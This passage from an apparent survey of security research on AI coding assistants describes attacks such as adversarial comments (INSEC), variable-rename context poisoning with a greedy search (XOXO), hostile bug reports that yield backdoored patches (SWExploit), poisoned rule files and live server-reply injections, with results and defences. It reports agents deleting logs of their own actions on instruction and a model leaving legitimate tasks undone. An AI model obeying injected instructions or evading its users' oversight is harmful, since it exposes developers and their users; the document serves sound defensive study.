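Jenko and colleagues conclude that stronger models keep more of their correctness under attack, and they warn that future models may be even more exposed. The table supports their conclusion, but their other results are mixed. On C++ and JavaScript tasks, the 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2 had a lower pass ratio (85% to 87%) than the 3-billion version (about 90%), though the 15-billion version did better than both. In a test on code from real repositories, the attack reduced exact line matches with the original code by 12% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct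 and by 5% for StarCoder-3B. The two commercial systems were also no more likely than the open ones to write insecure code under attack.

### What the attack depends on

The researchers varied one part of INSEC at a time, mostly on StarCoder-3B. The prepared starting comments alone gave a vulnerability rate of 50%, and a search from random starting comments gave 49%. Combining the prepared comments with the search gave 73%. A comment that somebody could write by hand, without any search, was therefore enough to make half the completions insecure. For some flaws, however, the search was essential. In a case with a miscalculated buffer, none of the starting comments gave a rate above 14%, but mutating a random one raised it to 63%.

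The comment's position and length also mattered. Placing it directly above the gap gave a rate of 73% and a pass ratio of 77%, while placing it at the start of the code gave 49% and 96%. One token was too short for a strong attack, and going beyond five tokens gained little on this model. At 80 tokens, both the rate and the pass ratio began to fall.

Most of the finished comments mix words and code with emojis or letters from other alphabets, and make little sense to a person. But the attack doesn't need these characters. When the researchers limited the search to ASCII (the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols), the rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct was 73.1%, compared with 72.5% without the limit.

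The comments also worked on models other than the ones they were optimised on. Comments optimised on StarCoder-3B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate of insecure completions from 22% to 55%, and those optimised on CodeLlama raised it to 59%. An attacker could therefore do most of the optimisation on a free model, where nobody can notice or limit the repeated requests.

### Could the same attacker do worse directly?

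Someone who can change every request has probably already compromised the developer's editor or connection. Jenko and colleagues give a malicious editor plug-in as their main example, and acknowledge that a plug-in can run any command the user can. A malicious plug-in could steal passwords or alter the developer's files without using a language model.

The researchers reply by comparing INSEC with other ways of producing insecure suggestions. An attacker could send the requests to a malicious model instead, but running one as good and as fast as a commercial service is expensive. In the first version of the study, Jenko and colleagues also considered altering the suggestions after they come back, but argued that adding flaws to finished code is difficult and costly, and can make the service slower and less useful.

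This explains why someone who wants insecure suggestions might use a comment, but not why someone who already controls the editor would want insecure suggestions. One possible reason is that a flaw in a finished product exposes everyone who uses it and looks like an ordinary programming mistake. The argument about altering suggestions is also weak for simple flaws, since a text substitution may be enough to replace a strong encryption function with a weak one.

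The threat is more plausible if the attacker controls only part of the prompt, such as a comment in a library that many people use. INSEC's results don't establish how well that would work, because the researchers put their comment at a fixed place in every request.

### Comments that ask for insecure code

*Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) studied an attacker of this kind, who can influence the comments, documentation or example code that a model reads. Its 2,800 trials covered four models and five types of flaw, using hand-written text instead of a search. On average, the share of insecure programs rose from 3.5% with neutral prompts to 37.4% with adversarial ones. The table shows the share for each kind of text.

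| Text in the prompt | CodeT5+ | CodeLlama | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Open instruction to use an insecure method | 20% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Hint, such as a remark that the code is only a prototype | 20% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Insecure example code | 20% | 20% | 75% | 10% |

The two commercial models wrote no insecure code from neutral prompts but were the most likely to write it when explicitly told to. Del Orbe and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may have made them easier to misdirect, but did not test this. GPT-4 mostly resisted hints and bad examples, so its high average comes largely from following explicit instructions in comments. Following them is a security problem only if the comment came from someone the developer shouldn't trust.

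The size of the overall increase is uncertain. The 37.4% figure gives each model equal weight, although CodeLlama had more than three times as many trials as GPT-4. Weighted by trials, the rise is from 5% to 31%. The study's figures are also inconsistent. Results by kind of text average about 35% and results by type of flaw average 25%, but with equal numbers of trials in each group, both averages should match the overall figure.

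Text placed shortly before the function worked best, with a success rate of 62%, compared with 23% for text at least 300 tokens away. This agrees with INSEC's results on position. However, the models date from December 2024 or earlier, and the prompts were at most 512 tokens long, while a current assistant may read many files at once.

### Tests on newer models and editors

Two later papers report related experiments, but neither repeats INSEC on the leading models of 2026. Zhao and Geng (2025), in *A Simple Adversarial Attack against Code Completion Engines*, used a similar attack for 12 CWEs, but again on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, including IBM's Granite 4.0. When a comment in a small web application described an insecure function, between 77% and 92% of the completions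 had a flaw of at least medium severity. On ordinary programming tasks, 2% to 5% did.

Those figures mainly measure how readily the models follow instructions in comments. The models were instructed to complete every part marked by such a comment, and some comments described tasks that are hard to do safely, such as running whatever system command a visitor to the website names. The ordinary tasks were also different programs, so the gap reflects the type of task as well as the comment. Munir and colleagues report that a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused an insecure request in plain English but carried it out when it appeared as a comment in unfinished code. They give only one example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

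In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four current editors that suggest a developer's next change (Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Zed and Trae). They tested each in 120 security-sensitive situations, and 78% of the results were insecure. There was no outside attacker, and any insecure material in the prompt came from the same project. Much of the problem seems to lie in the models. Zed's open model suggested weak cryptography in 90% of cases even when the surrounding code contained no insecure example to copy.

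Developers may not catch these flaws, as only 12% of those surveyed by Lyu and colleagues said they explicitly checked the security of suggestions. The editors also add recently viewed files and past edits to the prompt. In every test case, Zed's model suggested a password that the developer had typed and then undone, and secrets from a file that the developer had only viewed appeared in 70% of the suggestions.

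## Steering an assistant through shared code: XOXO

INSEC's attacker adds a comment to every request, which usually requires control of the developer's editor. Someone who works on the same project can influence the prompt without that control, because coding assistants read the project's code. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), short for cross-origin context poisoning, presents an attack in which one contributor renames something in shared code and the assistant then suggests code with a bug or a security flaw to another contributor. The renamed code works as before, and the attacker does not alter the victim's request.

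### How a colleague's code gets into the prompt

An assistant collects existing code, called the context, and sends it to the model with the developer's request so that the model can write code that fits the project. Štorek and colleagues recorded the network traffic of seven assistants to see what they sent. All seven included code from the file being edited, six added code from other files in the project, and two (GitHub Copilot and Cody) also took code from other projects. The extra code came mainly from files open in the editor and from earlier chats.

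The assistants merged all the context they had gathered into one prompt without marking who had written each part or how far to trust it. None of them let the developer view, limit or log that context.

The context given to a model can determine whether the code it writes is secure, even without an attacker. In *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote the missing part of a GIF reader for an image library. An image with a width of zero can make such a reader divide by zero. With four of the methods used to choose the context, the model's code passed its tests but failed on a zero-width GIF in every run. A fifth method happened to include the library's reader for another image format, which rejects zero dimensions, and the model copied that check every time. XOXO, by contrast, leaves all such checks in the context and changes only names.

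### The GitHub Copilot demonstration

The researchers tried the attack on Copilot with a small polling website built with Django, a Python framework. The victim had to add a feature that let visitors search the text of the poll questions. The attacker could guess that this code would go into `views.py`, where Django projects usually keep it, and knew that Copilot read the whole file. The attacker renamed one global variable in that file from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`.

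Before the change, Copilot suggested Django's own search tools, which make the visitor's text safe. After it, Copilot suggested a database query that included the text as typed, which allows SQL injection. Copilot made the insecure suggestion consistently over several sessions, and only with the new name. It also did so when `views.py` imported the variable from another file. Copilot's filter for insecure suggestions did not block this one.

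The attack worked on Copilot versions 1.239 to 1.243. The researchers reported it to GitHub, which fixed the problem before they submitted the paper. The fix doesn't necessarily stop attacks that use other renames, though.

Both variable names refer to raw queries, meaning SQL written by hand, so the project already contained a hint of the unsafe solution. The demonstration shows that a tiny change can switch an assistant from one solution to the other, but not how often a project contains a name that would have this effect.

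### Searching for harmful renames

XOXO finds such names with a search algorithm called Greedy Cayley Graph Search. The algorithm can rename functions, parameters, variables and class members, and in the code generation tests it takes the new names from a large collection of real Python code. The attacker can only send prompts and read the answers, in some cases with the probability of each token, so it cannot use the model's gradient to choose names as DAMP did.

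Those probabilities provide a measure of confidence. If the model writes the tokens t₁ to tₙ after a rename g, its confidence is the mean log-probability per token:

a(g) = (1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ).

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token tᵢ. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean log probability is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71. A mean closer to zero indicates more confidence. Averaging keeps long programs from scoring lower just because of their length.

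Unlike the score that guided ALERT, this one measures the model's confidence in whatever program it has just written, right or wrong. A low score suggests that the model is close to writing something different, but only tests can tell whether the program is wrong. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of renames. Apply each one alone, have the model write the program, and test it. Stop if it fails, and otherwise record the confidence.
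2. If no single rename works, sort them from the lowest confidence to the highest. Apply the first, then add the second, and so on, testing the program after each addition. Skip any rename whose old or new name has already been used.
3. If the program still passes, draw more renames and repeat until the limit on queries is reached.

A Cayley graph is a diagram in which each point represents a combination of changes and each line adds or undoes one change. Step 2 follows a single path through the graph, always choosing the most promising remaining rename.

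This shortcut depends on a property that the researchers call monotonicity:

min(a(g₁), a(g₂)) ≥ a(g₁g₂).

The inequality means that the model is no more confident after two renames together than after the more damaging one alone. Štorek and colleagues checked this with a t-test and found that renames that lower confidence separately tend to lower it further in combination. A t-test compares averages, so the result supports the inequality as a tendency, not as a rule for every pair. They also warn that the inequality may not hold for every type of model.

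If the tendency holds, adding another harmful rename seldom undoes the progress so far, so the attacker has little reason to try every combination. Twenty renames of different variables can be combined in 1,048,575 ways, but the search tries at most 39 of them, the 20 single renames and 19 combinations built up one rename at a time.

As an invented example, suppose the attacker can make three renames: A changes `total` to `buffer`, B changes `items` to `mode`, and C changes `count` to `target`.

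| Renames applied | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | passes |
| A | −0.25 | passes |
| B | −0.45 | passes |
| C | −0.35 | passes |
| B and C | −0.60 | passes |
| B, C and A | −0.80 | fails |

None of the three renames causes a failure alone. B leaves the model least confident, so the search starts with B and adds C. The inequality holds for this pair, because its value of −0.60 is below both B's −0.45 and C's −0.35. Adding A then makes the program fail. The search has tried five of the seven possible combinations, and the number it skips grows quickly with the number of renames.

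### Results on eight models

The main tests used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the corresponding extension of MBPP. For each problem, the researchers added three other solved problems from the same set to the prompt, as if they were code from the same project. The attacker changed only those three. An attack counted as successful if the model solved the problem with the original context but failed it with the altered one. With the original context, models solved the problem 68% of the time on average.

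*XOXO* measured security on the Python tasks in *CWEval*, a benchmark by Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025). Each task has one set of tests for whether the program works and another for whether it is secure. Both sets run the program and check its behavior, for example whether a crafted input makes it hang. An attack succeeded only if the program generated under attack worked and was insecure. This test is stricter than INSEC's, which never checked both on the same program.

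The table shows the attack success rate, with the average number of queries per attack in brackets.

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92% (145) | 98% (75) | 40% (4,690) |
| GPT 4.1 | 82% (150) | 41% (233) | 50% (4,144) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% (65) | 100% (22) | 54% (3,719) |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 91% (154) | 100% (20) | 67% (2,984) |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 86% (240) | 96% (80) | 64% (3,239) |
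| Codestral 22B | 79% (263) | 99% (37) | 63% (2,927) |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76% (299) | 85% (169) | 55% (3,813) |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 51% (492) | 75% (235) | 28% (5,839) |

In the version that Štorek and colleagues published in 2026, the attack's average success rate is 73.20%. The average is 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for vulnerabilities, where the highest rate is 66.67%. The insecure programs covered 17 CWEs. These averages count each open model twice, once with the confidence score and once without. Counting each model once would raise the overall average by less than one percentage point.

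The vulnerability rates appear to be based on only about 25 tasks, since the models' scores before the attack are all multiples of 4%. If so, GPT 4.1 solved 12 tasks securely (48%), and the attack's 50% success rate means that it worked on six of them. For Claude, it worked on four out of ten. The attack could not make the code vulnerable on many other tasks because the model's code was already insecure or broken. In Peng and colleagues' own tests over all five programming languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote working code in 78% of attempts, but the code was also secure in only 47% of attempts.

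Some of the flaws were subtle. In one task, GPT 4.1 had to write a function that redirects users only to addresses within a given domain, such as example.com. With the original context, the function accepted the domain itself and any address ending in a dot followed by the domain. After a rename in an unrelated function that writes text to a file, the model left out the dot. An attacker could register a different domain that ends in the same letters, and the function would send users there.

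### How much the guided search adds

Anthropic does not provide token probabilities, so the researchers attacked Claude without the confidence score. This unguided search tries one random rename after another and never combines them. They ran both searches on the six open models, with these average results:

| Test | Unguided search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75% (272 queries) | 80% (252 queries) |
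| MBPP+ | 91% (97 queries) | 93% (94 queries) |
| CWEval | 52% (3,883 queries) | 55% (3,754 queries) |

The largest gain from guidance was 8.8 percentage points, for DeepSeek Coder 33B on HumanEval+. On CWEval, one model, the same DeepSeek, resisted the guided search slightly better than the unguided one. Every vulnerability that the guided search produced in GPT 4.1's code needed only one renamed identifier. Most of XOXO's success with code generators therefore comes from trying many single renames, and combining them greedily adds a little.

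The confidence score seems to matter more for classifiers, which have a definite correct label. When CodeBERT had to tell whether two programs did the same thing, the guided search succeeded 72% of the time and ALERT 19%. The comparison somewhat favours XOXO, since ALERT accepts only names that suit their context. A variant that first learned which names tend to work needed just 46 queries per attack on CodeT5+, another classifier, in a test of spotting vulnerable code, although the learning took about 1.7 million queries.

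### How realistic the tests are

The researchers instructed the model to match the naming conventions and style of the supplied functions, reuse those functions where possible, and pay attention to any global variables. They also began the model's answer with a statement that it had done all this. They intended the prompt to resemble a typical assistant's, and they had seen real assistant prompts in the recorded traffic. But these instructions direct the model's attention to the names that the attacker changes. Running the attack without the instructions would show how much they affect the results.

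The supplied functions were also chosen at random, so most had nothing to do with the problem. A real assistant would more often include related code, which could make the attack easier because it has more influence on the answer, or harder because it may contain the safeguard that the model needs to copy.

The attacker must be able to commit code to the project. A person with that access could write the flaw into the code directly, but the project's history would record who had done it. Štorek and colleagues argue that XOXO shifts the blame to the victim, who accepts the assistant's suggestion and commits it under their own name. Avoiding blame is a plausible motive for an insider. However, XOXO is less certain to succeed than adding the flaw directly, because the victim may reject the suggestion, rewrite it or never ask for it.

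The attacker also needs a close copy of the victim's setup to run the search. The researchers consider this reasonable because issue trackers and feature requests often reveal what someone is working on, and anyone can study how an assistant gathers context. The attacker will find it harder to know which files the victim will have open, what they discussed with the assistant earlier, and how they will word the request. A rename found for one prompt may fail on another. In the benchmark tests, the search also had ready-made unit and security tests for a function the victim had not yet written.

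A careful reviewer would probably question some of the new names. In the redirect example, the attack renamed the variable holding the text to be written to a file from `results` to `adapter_mode`. In another, it renamed a function that builds a web address to `collection_measures`. The rename in the Copilot demonstration looks much more ordinary. The researchers cite CodeBLEU scores of mostly 96 or more out of 100 as evidence that the altered code looks natural, but CodeBLEU compares the altered code with the original, and changing one name hardly affects the score, however odd the new name is.

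Sending hundreds or thousands of queries gives a model many chances to fail at random. The researchers limited this by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero in the main tests. The assistants whose settings they could recover used temperatures between 0 and 0.2. When the researchers raised it to 1.0 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the success rate on HumanEval+ rose from 51% to nearly 100% and the average number of queries fell from 492 to 70. They conclude that higher temperatures make the attack easier, but at that setting a model's answers also vary when the prompt is unchanged. Anthropic does not guarantee identical answers even at zero, which may have inflated Claude's figures.

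### Renames compared with insecure examples

Renaming has a much smaller effect when the new name isn't chosen by searching for one that makes the model fail. Yu and colleagues tested newer models on 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, and tested changes to single parts of the context on three of those models. When they gave a project's security check a neutral name throughout the code, the share of secure programs fell by 3.1 percentage points. It fell by 4.6 points on tasks involving websites, where a name such as `check_permission` may help a model recognise the check. These figures are averages over tasks, whereas XOXO counts an attack as successful if any one of many renames works. The two results are compatible, but Yu and colleagues' figures are a better guide to the effect of ordinary renaming.

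Insecure example code was more harmful. Adding one real example from the same project raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even though the context still contained the correct security check. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies how coding agents copy such flaws from existing code into new code, and notes that an attacker could exploit this deliberately.

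*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) describes an attack of this type, which plants vulnerable examples in the material that a code generator searches. The examples are written to match likely requests and sometimes include comments that falsely describe them as secure. An attacker who can add code to a project may find this easier than searching for a rename, since one example can serve many requests. But unlike XOXO's altered code, the planted code contains a real flaw that a reviewer or a security scanner could find.

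### Countermeasures

Štorek and colleagues measured only one defence, adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model further on altered programs paired with the correct answers. They tried it on three small classifiers that label code as vulnerable or safe. The attack's success rate on CodeT5+ fell from 98% to 87%, and the average number of queries rose from 177 to 444. On CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, the success rate rose to over 99%, perhaps by chance. Because none of the three classifiers writes code, the test provides little evidence about whether such training would protect a coding assistant.

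The researchers discuss the other options without testing them:

- Replacing all names with neutral ones before the model reads the code would remove what the attack relies on. But models use names to understand code, so ordinary suggestions would probably get worse.
- Logging where each part of the context came from would help investigators trace an attack afterwards. The researchers consider full logs too expensive and suggest borrowing more economical methods from intrusion detection.
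- Processing code from different contributors separately would require a way to tell how much each part influenced the answer, which they think current methods cannot do.
- Having developers approve the context of every request would cost much of the time that the assistant saves.

Scanners can check the finished code without detecting the rename, but they miss some flaws. In an example from Peng and colleagues that resembles GPT 4.1's faulty redirect, a CodeQL rule caught two insecure ways of checking a web address, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one as dangerous. Security tests that run the code would catch the missing dot if someone thought to include an address that merely ends in the right letters.

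## Hostile issue reports and rule files given to coding agents

The attacker in XOXO needs permission to change a project's code, but anyone with a GitHub account can usually write an issue, a public message that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Many projects now have coding agents that read new issues. Agents also read descriptions of the outside tools they can use, and rule files, in which developers describe how an assistant should work on a project. An attacker can hide instructions in any of this material. If the agent follows them as part of its job, the attack is a prompt injection.

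An injection adds a task of the attacker's own, whereas a small perturbation such as renaming a variable leaves the task unchanged. A model that understood the code perfectly would give the same answer after a renaming, but it could understand an injection perfectly and still do harm by following the attacker's instructions. An agent with a terminal can also do harm through the commands it runs, for example by sending a password to the attacker before anyone has reviewed its code.

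In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a review of 78 studies, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) compare prompt injection with SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by keeping the user's text separate from the command. A language model receives the developer's request and the text of an issue as one sequence of tokens, and Maloyan and Namiot found no equally reliable way to separate them.

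### A patch that fixes the bug and adds a flaw

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, tested whether an issue could lead an agent to write a patch that fixes a real bug and passes the project's tests but also contains a security flaw. Their attack, SWExploit, rewrites a genuine bug report in three stages:

1. Analysis software runs the program on the input that triggers the bug, and looks for a function along the way where added code would actually run.
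2. A language model adds false technical details to the report, so that the flawed code seems to be part of the repair. It keeps most of the original description, because the agent still has to fix the real bug.
3. The agent writes a patch. If the flaw is missing, or nothing in the program calls it, the language model revises the report and the agent tries again, up to ten times.

The flawed code goes into a new branch of the program that runs only on a particular input known to the attacker.

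The researchers use two measures of success:

attack success rate = vulnerable patches / all patches

correct attack success rate = patches that are both correct and vulnerable / correct patches

Here "correct" means that the patch fixes the bug and passes the tests. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 78 are vulnerable and 40 are correct, and 32 of the correct ones are also vulnerable. The vulnerability rate is 78% among all patches and 80% (32/40) among correct ones. The rate among correct patches is a better measure of the danger, since a project would normally reject a patch that fails its tests.

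The researchers tested 12 combinations of three repair agents and five Claude and Gemini models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs. In the main tests, the flaw let an attacker run commands on the computer. The table shows five of the combinations, and its last column gives the share of correct patches that the researchers exploited.

| Agent and model | Bugs fixed, no attack | Bugs fixed under attack | Vulnerable, all patches | Vulnerable, correct patches | Exploited, correct patches |
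|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 45% | 83% | 87% | 45% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 30% | 77% | 75% | 44% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 41% | 77% | 80% | 10% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 11% | 73% | 91% | 73% |
| ExpeRepair, Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 48% | 70% | 75% | 42% |

Across all 12 combinations, 69% to 83% of all patches and 71% to 91% of correct patches were vulnerable. Three earlier attacks, which the researchers adapted for comparison, reached at most 8% and 20% respectively. The gap is partly due to the scoring, which counted a patch as vulnerable only if other code called the flawed function. SWExploit's third stage is designed to meet that condition, while the other attacks mostly produced functions that nothing called.

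The 91% comes from a combination that fixed only 11% of the bugs, or about 33 of them. The result for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 is more worrying. The agent fixed 45% of the bugs under attack, and 87% of those patches were vulnerable, so about 39% of the hostile reports led to a working but vulnerable patch.

The success rates rely on Bandit, a scanner that looks for known flaws in code without running it. To test whether attackers could exploit the flaws, Chen and colleagues wrote inputs meant to make the patched program create a directory, a harmless stand-in for a real attack. These inputs worked on 10% to 73% of the correct patches. The true share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't try every input that might reach the flaw.

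### Why ordinary tests miss the flaw

A patch passes the project's tests if the program returns the expected output for every test input. The tests don't check how the program behaves on other inputs. The new branch in the patch runs only on an input that isn't in the tests, so every test gives the same result with or without it.

More tests of the usual kind would hardly help. For example, if the branch ran only on one particular string of eight lowercase letters, a tester trying strings at random would have 26⁸, or about 209 billion, to choose from. Flaws of the kind INSEC produces are easier to find by running the code, because ordinary inputs reach the flawed code and a tester who knows the type of flaw can write an input that exposes it.

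The branch is still visible in the patch. A coverage tool, which records the lines that the tests run, would show that no test had reached it, and a reviewer might wonder why a fix for a date format needs to run system commands. The attack therefore depends on a careless reviewer or a project that merges patches automatically once the tests pass. Screening for hostile content was less promising. A detector of harmful language caught almost none of the hostile reports, which contain nothing offensive or openly dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, was right 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

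### Poisoned rule files: AIShellJack

SWExploit does damage through code that somebody must first merge. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that act immediately on the developer's computer. Many developers download rule files that strangers have shared online. The paper's testing system, AIShellJack, adds a harmful instruction to such a file, opens a project in an AI code editor, prompts the editor to reorganise the code according to the rules, and records every command the editor runs.

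The 314 instructions cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. The researchers tried all of them on five projects in Cursor, with Cursor choosing the model. On one of the projects, written in TypeScript, they also compared models and editors:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the editor | 83.4% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% |
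| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 52.2% |

The paper also gives 76.8% for Gemini in Cursor, but its breakdown of the results is consistent only with the figure of 73.9%. Of the two named models, Gemini was more vulnerable in Cursor and less vulnerable in Copilot, so the risk depends on both the model and the editor.

Across the five projects, the success rate was 91% for discovery (finding out what is on the machine), 68% for getting passwords and keys, 63% for securing lasting access and 56% for sending data out. The highest rate, 93% for initial access, comes from only 15 tests.

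A program judged each attack by comparing the commands the editor ran with the expected command. It counted an attack as successful if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts matched, or if any matching part went beyond routine setup. Because this rule is generous, two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with the program in 99.1% of cases, but found that only 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. If that share applies throughout, the top success rate of 83.4% falls to about 75% when only completed actions count.

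The conditions also favoured the attacker, because both editors could run any command without asking and the user's request told the editor to follow the poisoned file. Telling the editor to follow the file made little difference, though. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, 15 succeeded with the usual request and 18 or 19 with four other requests, including one that didn't mention the rules. The phrasing of the planted instruction mattered far more. Depending on the phrasing, between 0 and 19 out of 20 attempts succeeded.

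Removing the editor's access to the terminal would not be enough, because an agent can put a harmful command into source code that the developer later runs. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, lists flaws that other people had found in Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot and similar products. Some of these flaws didn't involve persuading a model. In one version of Claude Code, a project's configuration file could start a program before the developer was asked whether to trust the project, which a more cautious model would not have prevented.

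### Malicious issues and repositories in 2026

Later benchmarks test newer models with a wider range of hostile material. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) puts harmful requests into issues and accompanying material, such as comments and PDF files. In tests of Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard. Codex Desktop had the highest rate, 79.2%, according to Daniel Vaughan's account of the benchmark (2026). The benchmark has 696 issues, but Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* notes that they are all variants of six original issues from two Python projects, so the results may not apply to other projects.

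Almost all the refusals came from the models, and Sonnet 4.6 was more likely than the GPT models to block high-impact actions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the agent software around the models added little protection. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested an attack placed in the repository's files, and its results suggest that this software can still make a large difference. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the user made an ordinary request.

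| User's request | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 31% | 25% | 17% | 6% |
| Run the tests | 51% | 45% | 12% | 13% |
| Fix a bug | 5% | 15% | 0% | 3% |

When the user asked for the tests to be run, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Agent software can affect the outcome without refusing anything, for instance through the files it shows the model or the instructions it adds. What the user asked for made a similar difference, perhaps because asking an agent to run the tests already means asking it to execute whatever the test files contain.

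### Instructions that arrive while the agent works

Checking a repository in advance does not help if the hostile text arrives later. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied an attacker who controls a program the agent must communicate with, such as another team's server. The agent's task was to fix a failing test in a small to-do application. When the agent contacted the server, it received an error message with instructions to do something harmful as part of the fix, such as installing a package or sending a key to another address.

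The attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%) across ten harmful actions, four programming languages and five models. The scoring was stricter than AIShellJack's. For example, a dummy key counted as stolen only if it reached the attacker's address. One of the ten actions was repeating a failing test 100 times. When the attack made the agent do this, the average number of tokens rose from about 6,000 to 12 million, which could be expensive.

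These trials used mini-SWE-agent, a bare research agent. Commercial products resisted the attacks better. On the Python version of the task, attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 84.7% of the time in mini-SWE-agent and 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded 98.0% of the time in mini-SWE-agent and 58.7% in Claude Code. Both products blocked every attempt to loosen a folder's permissions but always deleted the record of the agent's own actions when told to. Some of their resistance depended on how the message was worded.

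Fu and colleagues also put exactly the same text in three places, with 45 trials for each model and place:

| Where the agent read the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log about the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| The server's reply to the agent | 93.3% | 97.8% |

They conclude that attacks are much more effective in a live reply than in a file. However, the attack text was written as a response to a failed test, so it fitted the server's reply and would have seemed odd in a document. A fairer comparison would also include text written to suit each place.

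### Attacks found on GitHub

All of these attacks came from researchers. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for real attacks by searching about 142.7 million GitHub issues, code submissions and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but that agents receive. They found 2,281 hidden messages to AI agents. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, or one in 3.3 million items searched. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that sort issues, review code or run automated checks.

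The researchers then gave the 43 attacks to five recent models, with imitation tools that recorded commands without running them. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-terra obeyed none of them. GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed 8 (19%). Its result may matter most in practice, because projects often use small, fast models to read every new issue.

Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, which stopped the attack but also left the legitimate task undone. It also gave no answer to six of them after the researchers removed the hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, an open benchmark, accounts for this by scoring both whether an agent completes its task and whether it resists the injection.

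The good results don't show that current models are safe from a determined attacker. Each model gave only one response per attack, and the attacks had not been tuned against these models. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a purpose-built injection that made Claude Code and Codex run an attacker's code, even when they used models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The search also covered only hidden text, so it would have missed a report like SWExploit's, which is entirely visible and reads like an ordinary bug report.

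### What vendors and developers can do

Vendors have fixed many individual flaws. Maloyan and Namiot describe how text in a project could once lead Copilot to turn on automatic approval in its own settings and then run commands without asking. Since August 2025, Microsoft has required the user to turn this setting on. Google's Gemini CLI had a flaw that let a crafted settings file run commands, and PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* lists versions before 0.39.1 as affected.

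Removing hidden comments before an agent reads an issue stopped all eight attacks that had otherwise succeeded in Nakibly and Babo's test, and at least one platform already does this. Removing them also deletes the notes that projects leave for their own agents, and it can't stop attacks in visible text.

Warnings in the agent's own instructions have had mixed results. In the *CARI* tests, after a general warning about unsafe messages, attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. A list of forbidden actions cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of similar, legitimate tasks. An action such as adding a key to a server can be an attack or a normal part of the job, and the list forbids it in both cases.

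Injection detectors perform badly once attackers adapt to them. Maloyan and Namiot list six detectors whose developers had reported that fewer than 12% of attacks got through, but between 78% and 93% got through when the attacks were tuned to each detector. The review is more reliable on such individual results than on its totals. The abstract gives 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while the introduction gives 31 and 12. The review also attributes AIShellJack's range of 41% to 84% to differences between types of action, but the figures come from different editors, models and projects.

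### Where injection and perturbation overlap

SWExploit has features of both. Its reports still describe the original bug, as a reworded request would, but add false details that change what the repair seems to require. An issue is supposed to tell the agent what to fix, so the agent isn't mistaking data for instructions when it follows one. It is relying on false information from a source it has to use, much as the models in *CodeCrash* relied on false comments. A rule against following instructions in issues would stop the agent from doing its job.

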